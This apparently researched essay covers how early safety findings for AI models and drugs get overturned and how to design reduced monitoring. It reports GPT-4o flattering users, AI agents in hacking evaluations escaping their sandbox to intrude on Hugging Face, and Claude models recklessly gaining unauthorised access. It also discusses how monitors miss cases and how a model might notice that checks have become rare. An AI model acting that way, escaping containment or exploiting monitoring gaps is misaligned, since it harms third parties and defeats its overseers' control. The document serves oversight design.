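The reversal took only days. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably have made the mistake worse. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also counted those ratings, so OpenAI had trained the model partly on a measure it then used to judge the model. Suppose users had approved of 70% of the old model's rated answers and 72% of the new one's. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have been surer of the two-point gain and more confident in a bad release.

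Different data would have helped, most obviously from a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI said it was adding. A longer test on the same users might also have worked, if people tire of flattery. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative warnings, even if the A/B results look good, and that rule would also have helped here. Whether it is a good rule depends on how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI gives no figure for that.

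The fault was also unusually easy to notice because so many users encountered it at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a rarer fault that harmed one user in 100,000 would still have reached 5,000 people in a week. But each of them would have seen what looked like an isolated bad answer, and two days of monitoring might not have been enough to find the fault.

### Claude's undetected quality faults

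Anthropic had a slower reversal later that year. It concerned the quality of Claude's answers rather than their safety, but the problem of detection was the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that this looked at first like normal variation in performance. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, these faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

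According to an Anthropic notice reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one fault degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, affecting more requests from August 29. Another fault lasted from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic had identified the cause of each fault and put a remedy in place by September 12, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

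Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problem. A second blog post, Willison's *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations did not pick up what users were reporting and that its privacy rules slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations. Both are problems with the kind of data, not the amount, so running the same evaluations more often would have produced further reassuring results while users were complaining.

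A similar problem affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. The first, on March 4, made the model think less by default so that it would respond faster. Users disliked this deliberate trade-off, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. The other two did damage that the company had not expected.

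On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. It had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. When users complained, engineers removed the model's instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The early finding was correct for the evaluations Anthropic first ran, but those did not include the one that would have shown the drop.

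The remaining fault lasted from March 26 to April 10. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. But a test that never leaves a session idle for an hour cannot trigger the fault, even if it is repeated many times. If 5% of real sessions had such a pause, a random sample of 300 real sessions would have included about 15 of them. Staff use was a poor substitute for such a sample because many employees were not using the exact public version, and an unrelated change to the display hid the fault in most sessions where they might have seen it.

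The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A detector for all traffic responds weakly to a change in one small group for the same reason. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

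### Three alerts before OpenAI found the Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious AI case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but AI agents in these tests broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates of the earlier warnings and of the decisions that followed.

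| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents communicating in an unapproved way and reaching the internet when they should not have | The research continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After a shared software service failed, a second alert led responders to a serious compromise of that service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
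| July 7 | The repairs were in place | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face took place | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 | A security tool raised a third alert, about activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |
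| July 20 | Responders connected their findings with the intrusion | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

The intrusion began two weeks after the June 27 alert. OpenAI discovered its own part in it nine days later, about eight weeks after the first observation in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

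More data would not have changed the June decision. The responders had an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it. Suspicious activity is expected in an evaluation of hacking ability, but it may still not be contained. In effect, the on-call staff let the run continue because nobody had shown it to be dangerous. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, just as swapping the hypotheses turns a test for deterioration into a test for safety.

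Resuming the evaluations on July 7 was a different mistake. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but by July 8 agents had reached the internet through another one. Evidence of safety has to be collected again after a repair, and the repaired system had been running for less than two days. By the rule of three, two days without a breach are compatible with as many as 1.5 breaches a day. Waiting a few more days with the evaluations switched off would not have lowered that figure, because only time spent on the risky activity counts as evidence. OpenAI could have resumed with a few closely watched runs, or kept the environment closed until specialists had tried to break out of it.

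OpenAI's security tools raised all three alerts during these weeks, but no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI confirms that it had focused this kind of monitoring on the use of its leading models for internal coding "rather than research workloads". It also says that its present system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

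That claim is plausible, but it was made in hindsight, after OpenAI had become better at recognising this particular behaviour. Anthropic tried similar new monitors on three of its own incidents. They caught two but missed the one that worried the company most, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

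Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The account of the May observation and the June alert therefore comes only from OpenAI.

### Why the clean coding record still stands

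In March 2026, two months before the first warnings, OpenAI reported five months of internal coding without a case in the highest severity category. The July intrusion did not refute this record, because it came from hacking evaluations, which were never part of the coding traffic. The estimate for coding may have been accurate. Refuting it would require finding serious cases that the monitor had missed in that traffic, or showing that the rate there was higher than the record allowed.

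The two activities differed in almost every respect that matters for an estimate. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use, and some of the tasks may have been impossible to solve as intended. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran a model through the same evaluation with ChatGPT's software and instructions, and its tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A rate measured under product conditions could therefore be a hundred times too low for a research run with the same model and task, so only data from the evaluations themselves could have revealed the risk.

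Anthropic had the same kind of gap. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it started to search its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found the first three of the four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest of the three was from April, so these evaluations had a clean record for about three months only because nobody had looked. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built the tests had known about the open internet connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

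The search's own result proved incomplete because it had missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found the fourth case in those transcripts, dating from January. Better coverage would have removed most of that seven-month delay.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later edited the transcripts to make it clearer that the environment was real, reran the models from the edited points and compared their choices. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless. The new conclusion came mainly from experiments on incidents Anthropic already knew about.

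### Rofecoxib and the missing first 18 months

In medicine, the delay was much longer for rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. In 2000, the VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in over 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach and bowel problems, but the patients taking it had more heart attacks. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the explanation at the time was that naproxen protected the heart.

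The trial could not test that explanation because it had no patients who took neither drug. Patients on rofecoxib would have twice as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen if either naproxen halved the risk or rofecoxib doubled it, with the other drug having no effect. More patients would have given a more precise ratio without showing which drug was responsible.

Such data already existed. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 trials in which Merck had compared rofecoxib with a placebo. HealthDay reports that 21 of them were complete by December 2000, and that those 21 together showed 2.18 times as many deaths and cardiovascular clotting events on rofecoxib as on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug almost four years later, in September 2004. The US Food and Drug Administration had prompted a label change in 2002, but conclusive evidence from a large enough randomised trial was still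 lacking, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. A rule to pool all placebo trials as they finished could have brought the warning forward by years.

APPROVe, the trial that led to the withdrawal, was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel. It also produced a second, narrower finding of safety. The 2005 publication stated that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment, and that event rates had been similar until then. Facing thousands of lawsuits, Merck relied on this finding to argue in court that short-term use had been safe, as NHPR's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) reports.

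In June 2006, the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the Vioxx paper. The investigators had tested whether the hazard ratio, the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo at a given moment, changed over time. They had planned to measure time on a logarithmic scale for this test but had used ordinary time. On the planned scale, the result was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07), according to the text quoted in *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006). The journal deleted the statements about 18 months.

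With a P-value of 0.07, the trial had not established that the risk changed over time, though it may have. Nobody could therefore use the trial to say when the risk began. According to Physician's First Watch (2006), the journal's statistical consultant wrote that "one could not conclude from the data" that a course of less than 18 months is safe. Merck still maintained that the risk rose only after 18 months.

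The trial's original analysis also left out cardiovascular events that occurred more than two weeks after a patient stopped taking the drug. HealthDay reports that a new analysis with these events suggested a difference from about the fourth month, although the numbers were too small for statistical significance. The omission mattered because 32% of the patients on rofecoxib stopped early because of side effects, compared with 25% on placebo, according to HealthDay. The consultant warned that these early departures may have biased the estimates. For example, if a patient stopped taking the drug because of side effects and had a heart attack a month later, the original analysis would have excluded it. If rofecoxib itself caused more patients to stop, the analysis would also have missed more of these heart attacks in the rofecoxib group.

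The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), tried to follow every patient for at least a year after treatment. It found 59 serious events on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.79. The ratio did not change substantially over time, and the data were consistent with an early rise in risk that lasted for a year after treatment ended.

### How a constant risk can look like a late one

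Even with every event counted, a risk that is present from the first day can take a long time to become visible. APPROVe had about 1,300 patients in each group. A recent review, *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*, gives the event rates as 1.5 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. If these rates had applied from the start and nobody had dropped out, the first six months would have produced about ten events on rofecoxib and five on placebo. With numbers this small, the difference would be statistically significant less than one time in five. After 18 months, the chance would be roughly one in two. (The same review still tells its readers that the increase took 18 months to become significant. That may be true, but it is easy to mistake for a statement about when the risk began.)

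British medical records show later evidence overturning an early finding of safety for the drug rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* used these records to compare people taking the drug with people who had taken it in the past, and repeated the analysis as data accumulated after the drug came on the market.

| Time since the drug came on the market | Estimated risk relative to past users | 95% confidence interval |
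|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.51 | 0.06 to 4.33 |
| 2 years | 1.48 | 0.95 to 2.32 |
| 3 years | 1.46 | 1.18 to 1.81 |

After one year, the best estimate was that rofecoxib halved the risk, though the data were also compatible with a fourfold increase. Between the second and third years the estimate hardly changed, but it became statistically significant because the confidence interval narrowed. In this case, more data of the same kind did help. The estimate from the whole period was lower, at 1.18, so the first significant result may have overstated the effect, as results from trials that stop early tend to do.

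An AI developer can make the same error about timing. Suppose a model causes a certain serious harm once every 18 months on average, at a constant rate. The chance that it causes none in its first year is about 51%. If the harm then occurs in the thirteenth month, the developer may blame a change it made in the twelfth, but undoing that change will not remove a risk that was there from the start. The developer would do better to search the earlier logs for near misses and for harms that its monitor did not recognise.

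Reporting only early results can also hide a reversal that has already happened. In a journal article, the painkiller celecoxib appeared to cause fewer ulcers than other painkillers after six months. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the researchers already had results for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage, and did not disclose them. A rule set in advance to report the full period would have prevented this omission without any further data.

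### Google Flu Trends

From 2008, Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. At first its estimates closely matched the official figures, which the government compiled from doctors' reports and published a week or two later. This was a finding of accuracy rather than safety. In spring 2009 the tool badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu, and Google revised it. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were at times about twice the official figures, and David Lazer and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2014 that they had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

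Google had an enormous number of searches but only a few winters of flu to compare them with. It looked through millions of search terms for those that rose and fell with the disease, and over so few winters many terms will match just because they are popular in cold weather. More searches from the same winters could not have separated these terms from the useful ones, but the 2009 outbreak did because it came in spring.

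People discovered the errors because doctors and officials kept counting patients. If the government had stopped its own count in 2008 because the search estimates matched it so closely, it would have had nothing to compare them with in 2013.

### How often do early findings fail?

This section includes only cases in which someone later reversed an early judgement. There must be many updates, drugs and forecasting tools that looked fine at first and stayed fine, but nobody writes incident reports about them. These cases can therefore show how an early finding goes wrong but not how often, because that would require a count of all early findings, including those that held up.

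Hindsight also makes the testers' unease about GPT-4o and the June 27 alert at OpenAI look decisive. If OpenAI's staff had correctly dismissed a hundred similar alerts that year, their decision about this one would look more reasonable, and a rule requiring a pause after every alert would have caused a hundred unnecessary pauses.

The few available counts do not show reliably how often later evidence overturns an early finding of safety. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since launch. If the sycophantic update was one of the five and the early findings for the other four were correct, the failure rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%.

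Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A first filter looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review, so this finding depends on the filter not having missed serious cases in the other 98%. The search also doesn't give a rate of reversals, because the 481 million is a count of transcripts rather than of occasions when the company had concluded that something was safe.

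*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. Without the number of test runs, this count can't be converted to a rate, which would be far higher if there were 10,000 runs than if there were a billion.

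Selection can also hide reversals, because a mistaken all-clear is found only if someone keeps monitoring. Suppose a developer gives 200 all-clears, ten of them wrong. It keeps monitoring after a random half of them and finds the five mistakes in that half. If it publishes only those five, outsiders see only failures. If it publishes all 200 results, outsiders calculate a failure rate of 2.5%, half the true rate of 5%, because the other five mistakes were never found.

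Outsiders cannot correct for this without the underlying records. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what independent investigators would need after an incident like the one at Hugging Face includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers over the training data to count similar incidents.

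## How can monitoring be reduced without being stopped?

A developer that still examines one interaction in a hundred can discover that it was wrong to judge the model safe, but only after more harm than under full monitoring. The developer can calculate the extra harm with fairly simple arithmetic.

### What a 1% sample misses

Suppose the developer examines a randomly chosen share *s* of all interactions, and its monitor has recall *r*. It catches a harmful interaction only if that interaction falls into the sample and the monitor flags it, which has probability *sr*. On average, the first catch is therefore harmful interaction number

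1/(*sr*)

just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. With a 1% sample and 80% recall, this is 125, so 124 harmful interactions go unnoticed before the developer catches one. If the same monitor examined everything, the average would be 1.25. Luck also makes a large difference. Half the time the first catch comes by the 87th harmful interaction, but one time in twenty it takes more than 370.

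The harm rate does not appear in the formula because the formula's result is a number of harmful interactions, not days. On a service with a million interactions a day, 125 harmful interactions take 12.5 days to occur at a harm rate of one in 100,000, and more than three years at one in ten million. The expected number of missed cases is 124 at either rate, so a long clean record can show that a harm is rare but does not lower that number.

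For a minor harm, such as a needlessly rude answer, missing 124 cases may be acceptable in return for a hundredfold saving. The developer catches the 125th, corrects the fault and protects later users. If the harm is usable help with a weapon, or advice that leads someone to stop a vital medicine, catching the 125th case doesn't undo the first 124. Even a full review of yesterday's conversations comes too late for such harms, so the monitor has to act during the conversation, as Schirmer and colleagues argue. They also suggest running further, targeted checks only after a first alarm. A developer could then run a cheap classifier on all traffic and save money by reserving expensive reviews for the conversations it flags, but would still miss whatever the classifier misses.

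A developer can also save money by checking long conversations less often. The cost of an AI monitor depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), and prices per token differ roughly tenfold between model tiers. In a conversation of 100 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 5,050 messages in total. If it rereads only after every tenth message, it reads 550, and the developer learns of a problem at most nine messages later. A monitor that reads only the newest message each time reads 100, but it can't recognise an attack spread over several messages.

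### Sampling risky uses more heavily

In a plain random sample, reviewers spend almost all their time on harmless interactions. The developer can instead score every interaction with a classifier and sample the risky-looking ones more often. The share of harmful interactions in this sample is far higher than the true harm rate, but the developer can correct this bias exactly by counting each sampled interaction as 1/*p* interactions, where *p* is the probability it had of being sampled.

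Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million interactions as risky. Reviewers read half of these and one in 200 of the other 990,000, which makes 9,950 interactions in all. They find 150 harmful interactions in the risky group and one in the rest. The estimate is

150 × 2 + 1 × 200 = 500 harmful interactions per million

or 0.05%. Without the weights, the developer would have reported 151 out of 9,950, or 1.5%, which is 30 times too high. A plain random sample of the same size would have found only about five harmful interactions.

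The single case outside the risky group contributes 200 of the estimated 500, so the estimate is still imprecise. If 300 of 500 harmful interactions really are in the risky group, the standard error is about 200 per million, only slightly below the 223 for a plain random sample. If the classifier puts 475 of them there, the standard error falls to about 74. Sampling risky uses more heavily always finds more cases of the kinds the classifier recognises, but it makes the estimated rate much more precise only if the classifier misses few harmful interactions.

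The same trade-off affects how many harmful interactions are missed before reviewers catch one. If reviewers recognize 80% of the harmful interactions they read, and 300 of the 500 harmful interactions are in the risky group, they catch the first one after about four harmful interactions instead of 125. For a kind of harm that the classifier never marks as risky, they catch the first case after 250, because they now read fewer ordinary conversations than before. If the developer stopped sampling ordinary conversations altogether, reviewers would never catch that kind of harm, and no weighting could correct the estimate.

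Social media companies have used such methods for years. Facebook (2019) described sampling views of posts so that its estimate of violating content would include posts that nobody had detected or reported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. The system draws posts in proportion to their number of views and their risk score, with a small addition to every score so that each post has some chance of selection. The scores only affect which posts are sampled, so if they become less accurate, the estimate usually becomes less precise rather than biased.

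A language model then labels the sampled posts, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Its mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of interactions are harmful, and that the labelling model recognises 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will report a rate of 0.19%, and about half of its flags will be wrong. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction, which uses the reported rate *m*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*:

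(*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

Here the correction recovers the 0.1% rate, but it is of little use for much rarer harms. If the true rate is one in 100,000, an error of just 0.01 percentage points in *f* is ten times that rate. For harms this rare, people have to confirm the flagged cases one by one.

Weighted sampling can help greatly when human labels are scarce. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) estimated a total of $13.85 billion in research money from 651 administrative texts, using 100 human labels at a time. The typical error was $1.08 billion with uniform sampling and $0.16 billion with sampling guided by AI predictions. Much of that gain came from the unequal sums of money, since weighting by dollars alone reduced the error to $0.32 billion. Chatbot interactions have no such obvious sizes, so a developer should expect a smaller gain.

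### How long to wait between checks

Some checks come in rounds, for instance when specialists review a large sample and rerun the prepared tests. Suppose a round costs *c*, behavioural shifts arrive at a rate of λ per year, and an undetected shift causes harm worth *d* per year. If the developer waits *T* years between rounds, it pays *c*/*T* per year for checking. A shift can begin at any point between two rounds, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval, a step that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also uses for machines. The total cost per year is

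*c*/*T* + λ*dT*/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*d*/2, is zero:

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*d*))

*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives the same rule for machines whose failures can be found only by inspection. In its worked example, the approximation costs less than half a percent more than the exact optimum.

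If a monitoring round costs $50,000, shifts occur on average once every five years (λ = 0.2), and an undetected shift does $10 million of harm a year, the best interval between rounds is about 0.22 years, or 82 days.

| Interval | Checks, per year | Undetected shifts, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $2,610,000 | $19,000 | $2,630,000 |
| 30 days | $608,000 | $82,000 | $690,000 |
| 82 days | $223,000 | $225,000 | $447,000 |
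| 1 year | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |

Because of the square root, the interval would grow only tenfold, to 2.2 years, if shifts became a hundred times rarer. It becomes infinite only if λ or *d* is zero, meaning that the model can't get worse or would do no harm if it did. A clean record can support a low λ, but it can't establish that λ is zero.

The formula assumes that the model stays in service indefinitely. If the developer will withdraw it in *H* years, one more check halfway through saves about λ*dH*²/4. With the same figures, that is less than the $50,000 cost of the check if *H* is under 115 days. A firm withdrawal date is therefore a better reason than a clean record to skip the remaining checks, provided that people lose access to the model on that date.

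λ is the hardest number to obtain. A developer that has seen one shift in five years would estimate 0.2 per year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 1.1. The best time between checks could then be anywhere from 35 days to 17 months. A developer that has seen no shifts in one year can only say that λ is probably below three per year, and a rate of three would call for a check every 21 days. Few models stay in service long enough to estimate λ precisely, and the rate in older models may be a poor estimate of the rate in a new one.

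Moderate errors in λ raise the total cost relatively little. If the true rate is four times the assumed one, or a quarter of it, the total cost is 25% above the lowest possible. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, found that profit was similarly insensitive to the inspection interval for a machine that earns $1,000 a day and has a 1% chance of failing each day. With inspections at $100 each, the best interval was 4.66 days and the profit $906 a day, but inspecting only every ten days still earned $894 a day. When the machine became twice as likely to fail, the best interval shortened to 3.41 days. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a schedule that minimises the worst-case cost when the failure probability is unknown.

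The developer can remove some of the uncertainty by checking after each of its own updates, regardless of the schedule. λ then has to cover only the shifts that come without warning, such as new methods of misuse. The developer should also allow for checks that miss a shift. Kaio and Osaki's formula for imperfect inspections shortens the best interval from 82 days to 67 if each check misses one shift in five. This assumes that the next check is just as likely to find a shift that the last one missed.

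For irreversible harms, *d* is the formula's least reliable input. At $10 billion a year, the formula gives an interval of less than three days, and some people would refuse to put a price on the harm at all. In these cases, periodic checks can supplement continuous monitoring but not replace it.

### Factory rules for relaxing and restoring inspection

Factories have long cut inspection when quality is good. The American engineer Harold Dodge published a rule for production lines in 1943, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out in two steps:

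1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction *f*. On finding a bad item, return to step 1.

The inspector replaces each bad item with a good one. If a share *p* of the items is bad, the share that the inspector examines in the long run is

*f*/(*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

With *i* = 1,000 and *f* = 1%, the plan gives these results:

| Bad items produced | Share inspected | Bad items that leave the factory |
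|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.0099% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.097% |
| 0.36% | 27% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.004% |

No more than about 0.26% of outgoing items are bad, whatever the quality of production. The plan reduces inspection after a run of good results. This does little harm because some inspection always continues, and finding one bad item restores full inspection. The same rule would be a very poor way to decide when to end a review.

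The plan assumes that inspectors find a bad item before it ships. An AI developer usually finds a harmful answer after the user has read it. The developer gets the protection in the last column only if its monitor examines each answer before the user sees it. Otherwise the plan sets a sensible amount of monitoring but doesn't limit the harm that reaches users.

The 0.26% limit also depends on what engineers call statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability that an item is bad, with every item independent of the others. AI traffic has neither property. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a limit even without statistical control, but a different one. By the formula in Hryniewicz's review, it is

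(1/*f* − 1)/(1/*f* + *i*)

which is 9% in this example, 34 times the original limit. To reach it, production has to be perfect during full inspection and entirely bad during sampling. The inspector then passes 1,000 good items, and an average of 99 bad ones slip through before the sample catches the hundredth. That makes 99 bad items in 1,100.

Hryniewicz reports that critics call this limit unrealistic because it assumes an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. That objection is fair for a machine that makes bolts, but weaker for an AI service, where attackers, and perhaps the model itself, might notice that checks had become rare. The developer can make this harder to notice by sampling completed interactions and keeping the current sampling rate secret. The developer can also require a longer clean run. With *i* = 100,000, even such an adversary could get only 0.1% of bad items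 through.

In 1964, the statistician F. S. Hillier studied a sudden jump from good to bad quality, which is closer to an ordinary behavioural shift. Here too, an average of 99 bad items get through before one is caught, as the formula 1/(*sr*) implies when recall is perfect.

The abrupt return to full inspection in Dodge's plan was unpopular because it disrupted the inspectors' work. Later plans lower the sampling rate in several steps. Another variant examines the next four items after a bad one, to catch faults that come in clusters. An AI developer could similarly read the same user's other conversations after a harmful one.

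### Switching rules for batches

The international standard ISO 2859-1 applies the same idea to goods that arrive in batches. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises when to change the level of inspection:

| Current inspection | Event | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A running score of good results reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal |
| Normal | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
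| Tightened | Five consecutive batches pass | Normal |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | Discontinue inspection |

In the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which has very similar rules, to "discontinue" inspection means to stop accepting batches by sampling until the supplier has corrected the problem. Inspection then resumes at the tightened level, so the term does not mean that monitoring can end.

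The American standard also allows reduced inspection only if results are good and production is steady. If production becomes irregular, normal inspection returns even if no batch has failed. This is probably the most useful rule for AI developers to copy. They could return to normal monitoring whenever there is a new model version, a new tool or a surge of unfamiliar requests, without waiting for someone to find a harmful answer. The standard also applies its switching rules to each class of defect separately, so a developer could relax its checks for rudeness and leave those for self-harm as they are.

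Other parts of the standards suit AI models less well. The American standard calls for each batch to contain items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. A day's traffic to one model version meets the time condition, but it mixes homework, medical questions and computer code, so each major use would need its own batches. The sampling tables start at a defect rate of 0.01%, and the standard states that they are unsuitable for rates measured in parts per million. On a service with a million interactions a day, a rate of 0.01% means 100 harmful interactions daily, which is too many if the harm is serious.

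The rules also depend on a buyer who can refuse a batch. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) states that the aim is to put economic and psychological pressure on the supplier, who loses money when the buyer refuses one. A developer that inspects its own model feels no such pressure unless somebody else can refuse the result.

### Keeping logs for later review

If the developer stores all interactions, it can examine a few now and return to the rest when it has a reason. Suppose it examines a 1% sample and finds its first harmful case after missing 124 others. It can then run the monitor over the whole log and, if the monitor detects 80% of harmful cases, find about 99 of those it missed. It can also warn the affected users, close accounts and learn when the problem began. Anthropic searched old transcripts this way in 2026 and found an incident from seven months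 earlier.

Logs can't prevent the harm, and searching them takes work. At a harm rate of one in 100,000, the 125 cases are spread over 12.5 million interactions. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions, the search produces about 12,500 false flags along with the 99 real cases. People would need more than 400 hours to read them all at two minutes each. A slower and more accurate model could clear most of the flags first, but it might discard some real cases.

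The developer has to keep logs for at least as long as it waits between checks. If it checks every 82 days but deletes conversations after 30, about 63% of the shifts it finds will have begun before the oldest surviving conversation. If harms also take 60 days to surface, the logs should cover at least 142 days. The developer should also record each sampled interaction's probability of selection, because nobody can calculate the weights without it.

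However, Rao and colleagues describe privacy and other obstacles to keeping and sharing logs. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, since timestamps and details of what an AI agent did can still identify a user. Logs may also be scattered across many servers, which makes it hard to reconstruct a long agent task. For models whose weights anyone can download, the developer may have no logs at all.

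One compromise is to delete the text of interactions early and keep only the monitor's scores, the type of use and the date. A rise in flagged interactions would still be visible, but without the text, a person cannot confirm that a flag was right and a better monitor cannot find what the old one missed. Another option is to keep the full text only for flagged cases and a random sample, which protects most users' privacy but limits any later search to the text that was kept.

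Some customers may not allow a developer to store any of their traffic. The developer can't review that traffic later to make up for reduced live monitoring, so live monitoring of these customers should be among the last it cuts.

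## What should a rule for reducing monitoring say, and who should decide?

A developer that writes its rule after seeing the data can choose one that the model passes, for example by deciding that a failure was harmless or that a gap in coverage did not matter. To prevent this, it has to settle at least eight things in advance. Suppose a phone company has a chatbot on its website that answers questions from 20,000 customers a week. People currently read the chats of 500 of them each week, and the company would like to read fewer.

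| To settle in advance | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Harm | A false statement about a price, refund or cancellation that could cost the customer $20 or more |
| Unit counted | One customer, drawn at random from the week's log, with all of that week's chats |
| Tolerated rate | 0.2% of customers |
| Permitted chance of a false all-clear | 5% each time the test starts: 4% for the test itself and 1% for the estimate of recall |
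| Test | A bet that reviewers will find harm to 0.08% of customers, against a rate of 0.16% or more. The model passes when $1 has grown to $25. |
| Recall and coverage | Recall of at least 80%. The rule covers website chats only, so phone calls stay under full monitoring. |
| Events that void the conclusion | A new model version, new instructions, a new tool or language, measured recall below 80%, or a confirmed harm after the reduction |
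| Lower level | 50 customers a week instead of 500. Any voiding event restores the 500 and restarts the test. |

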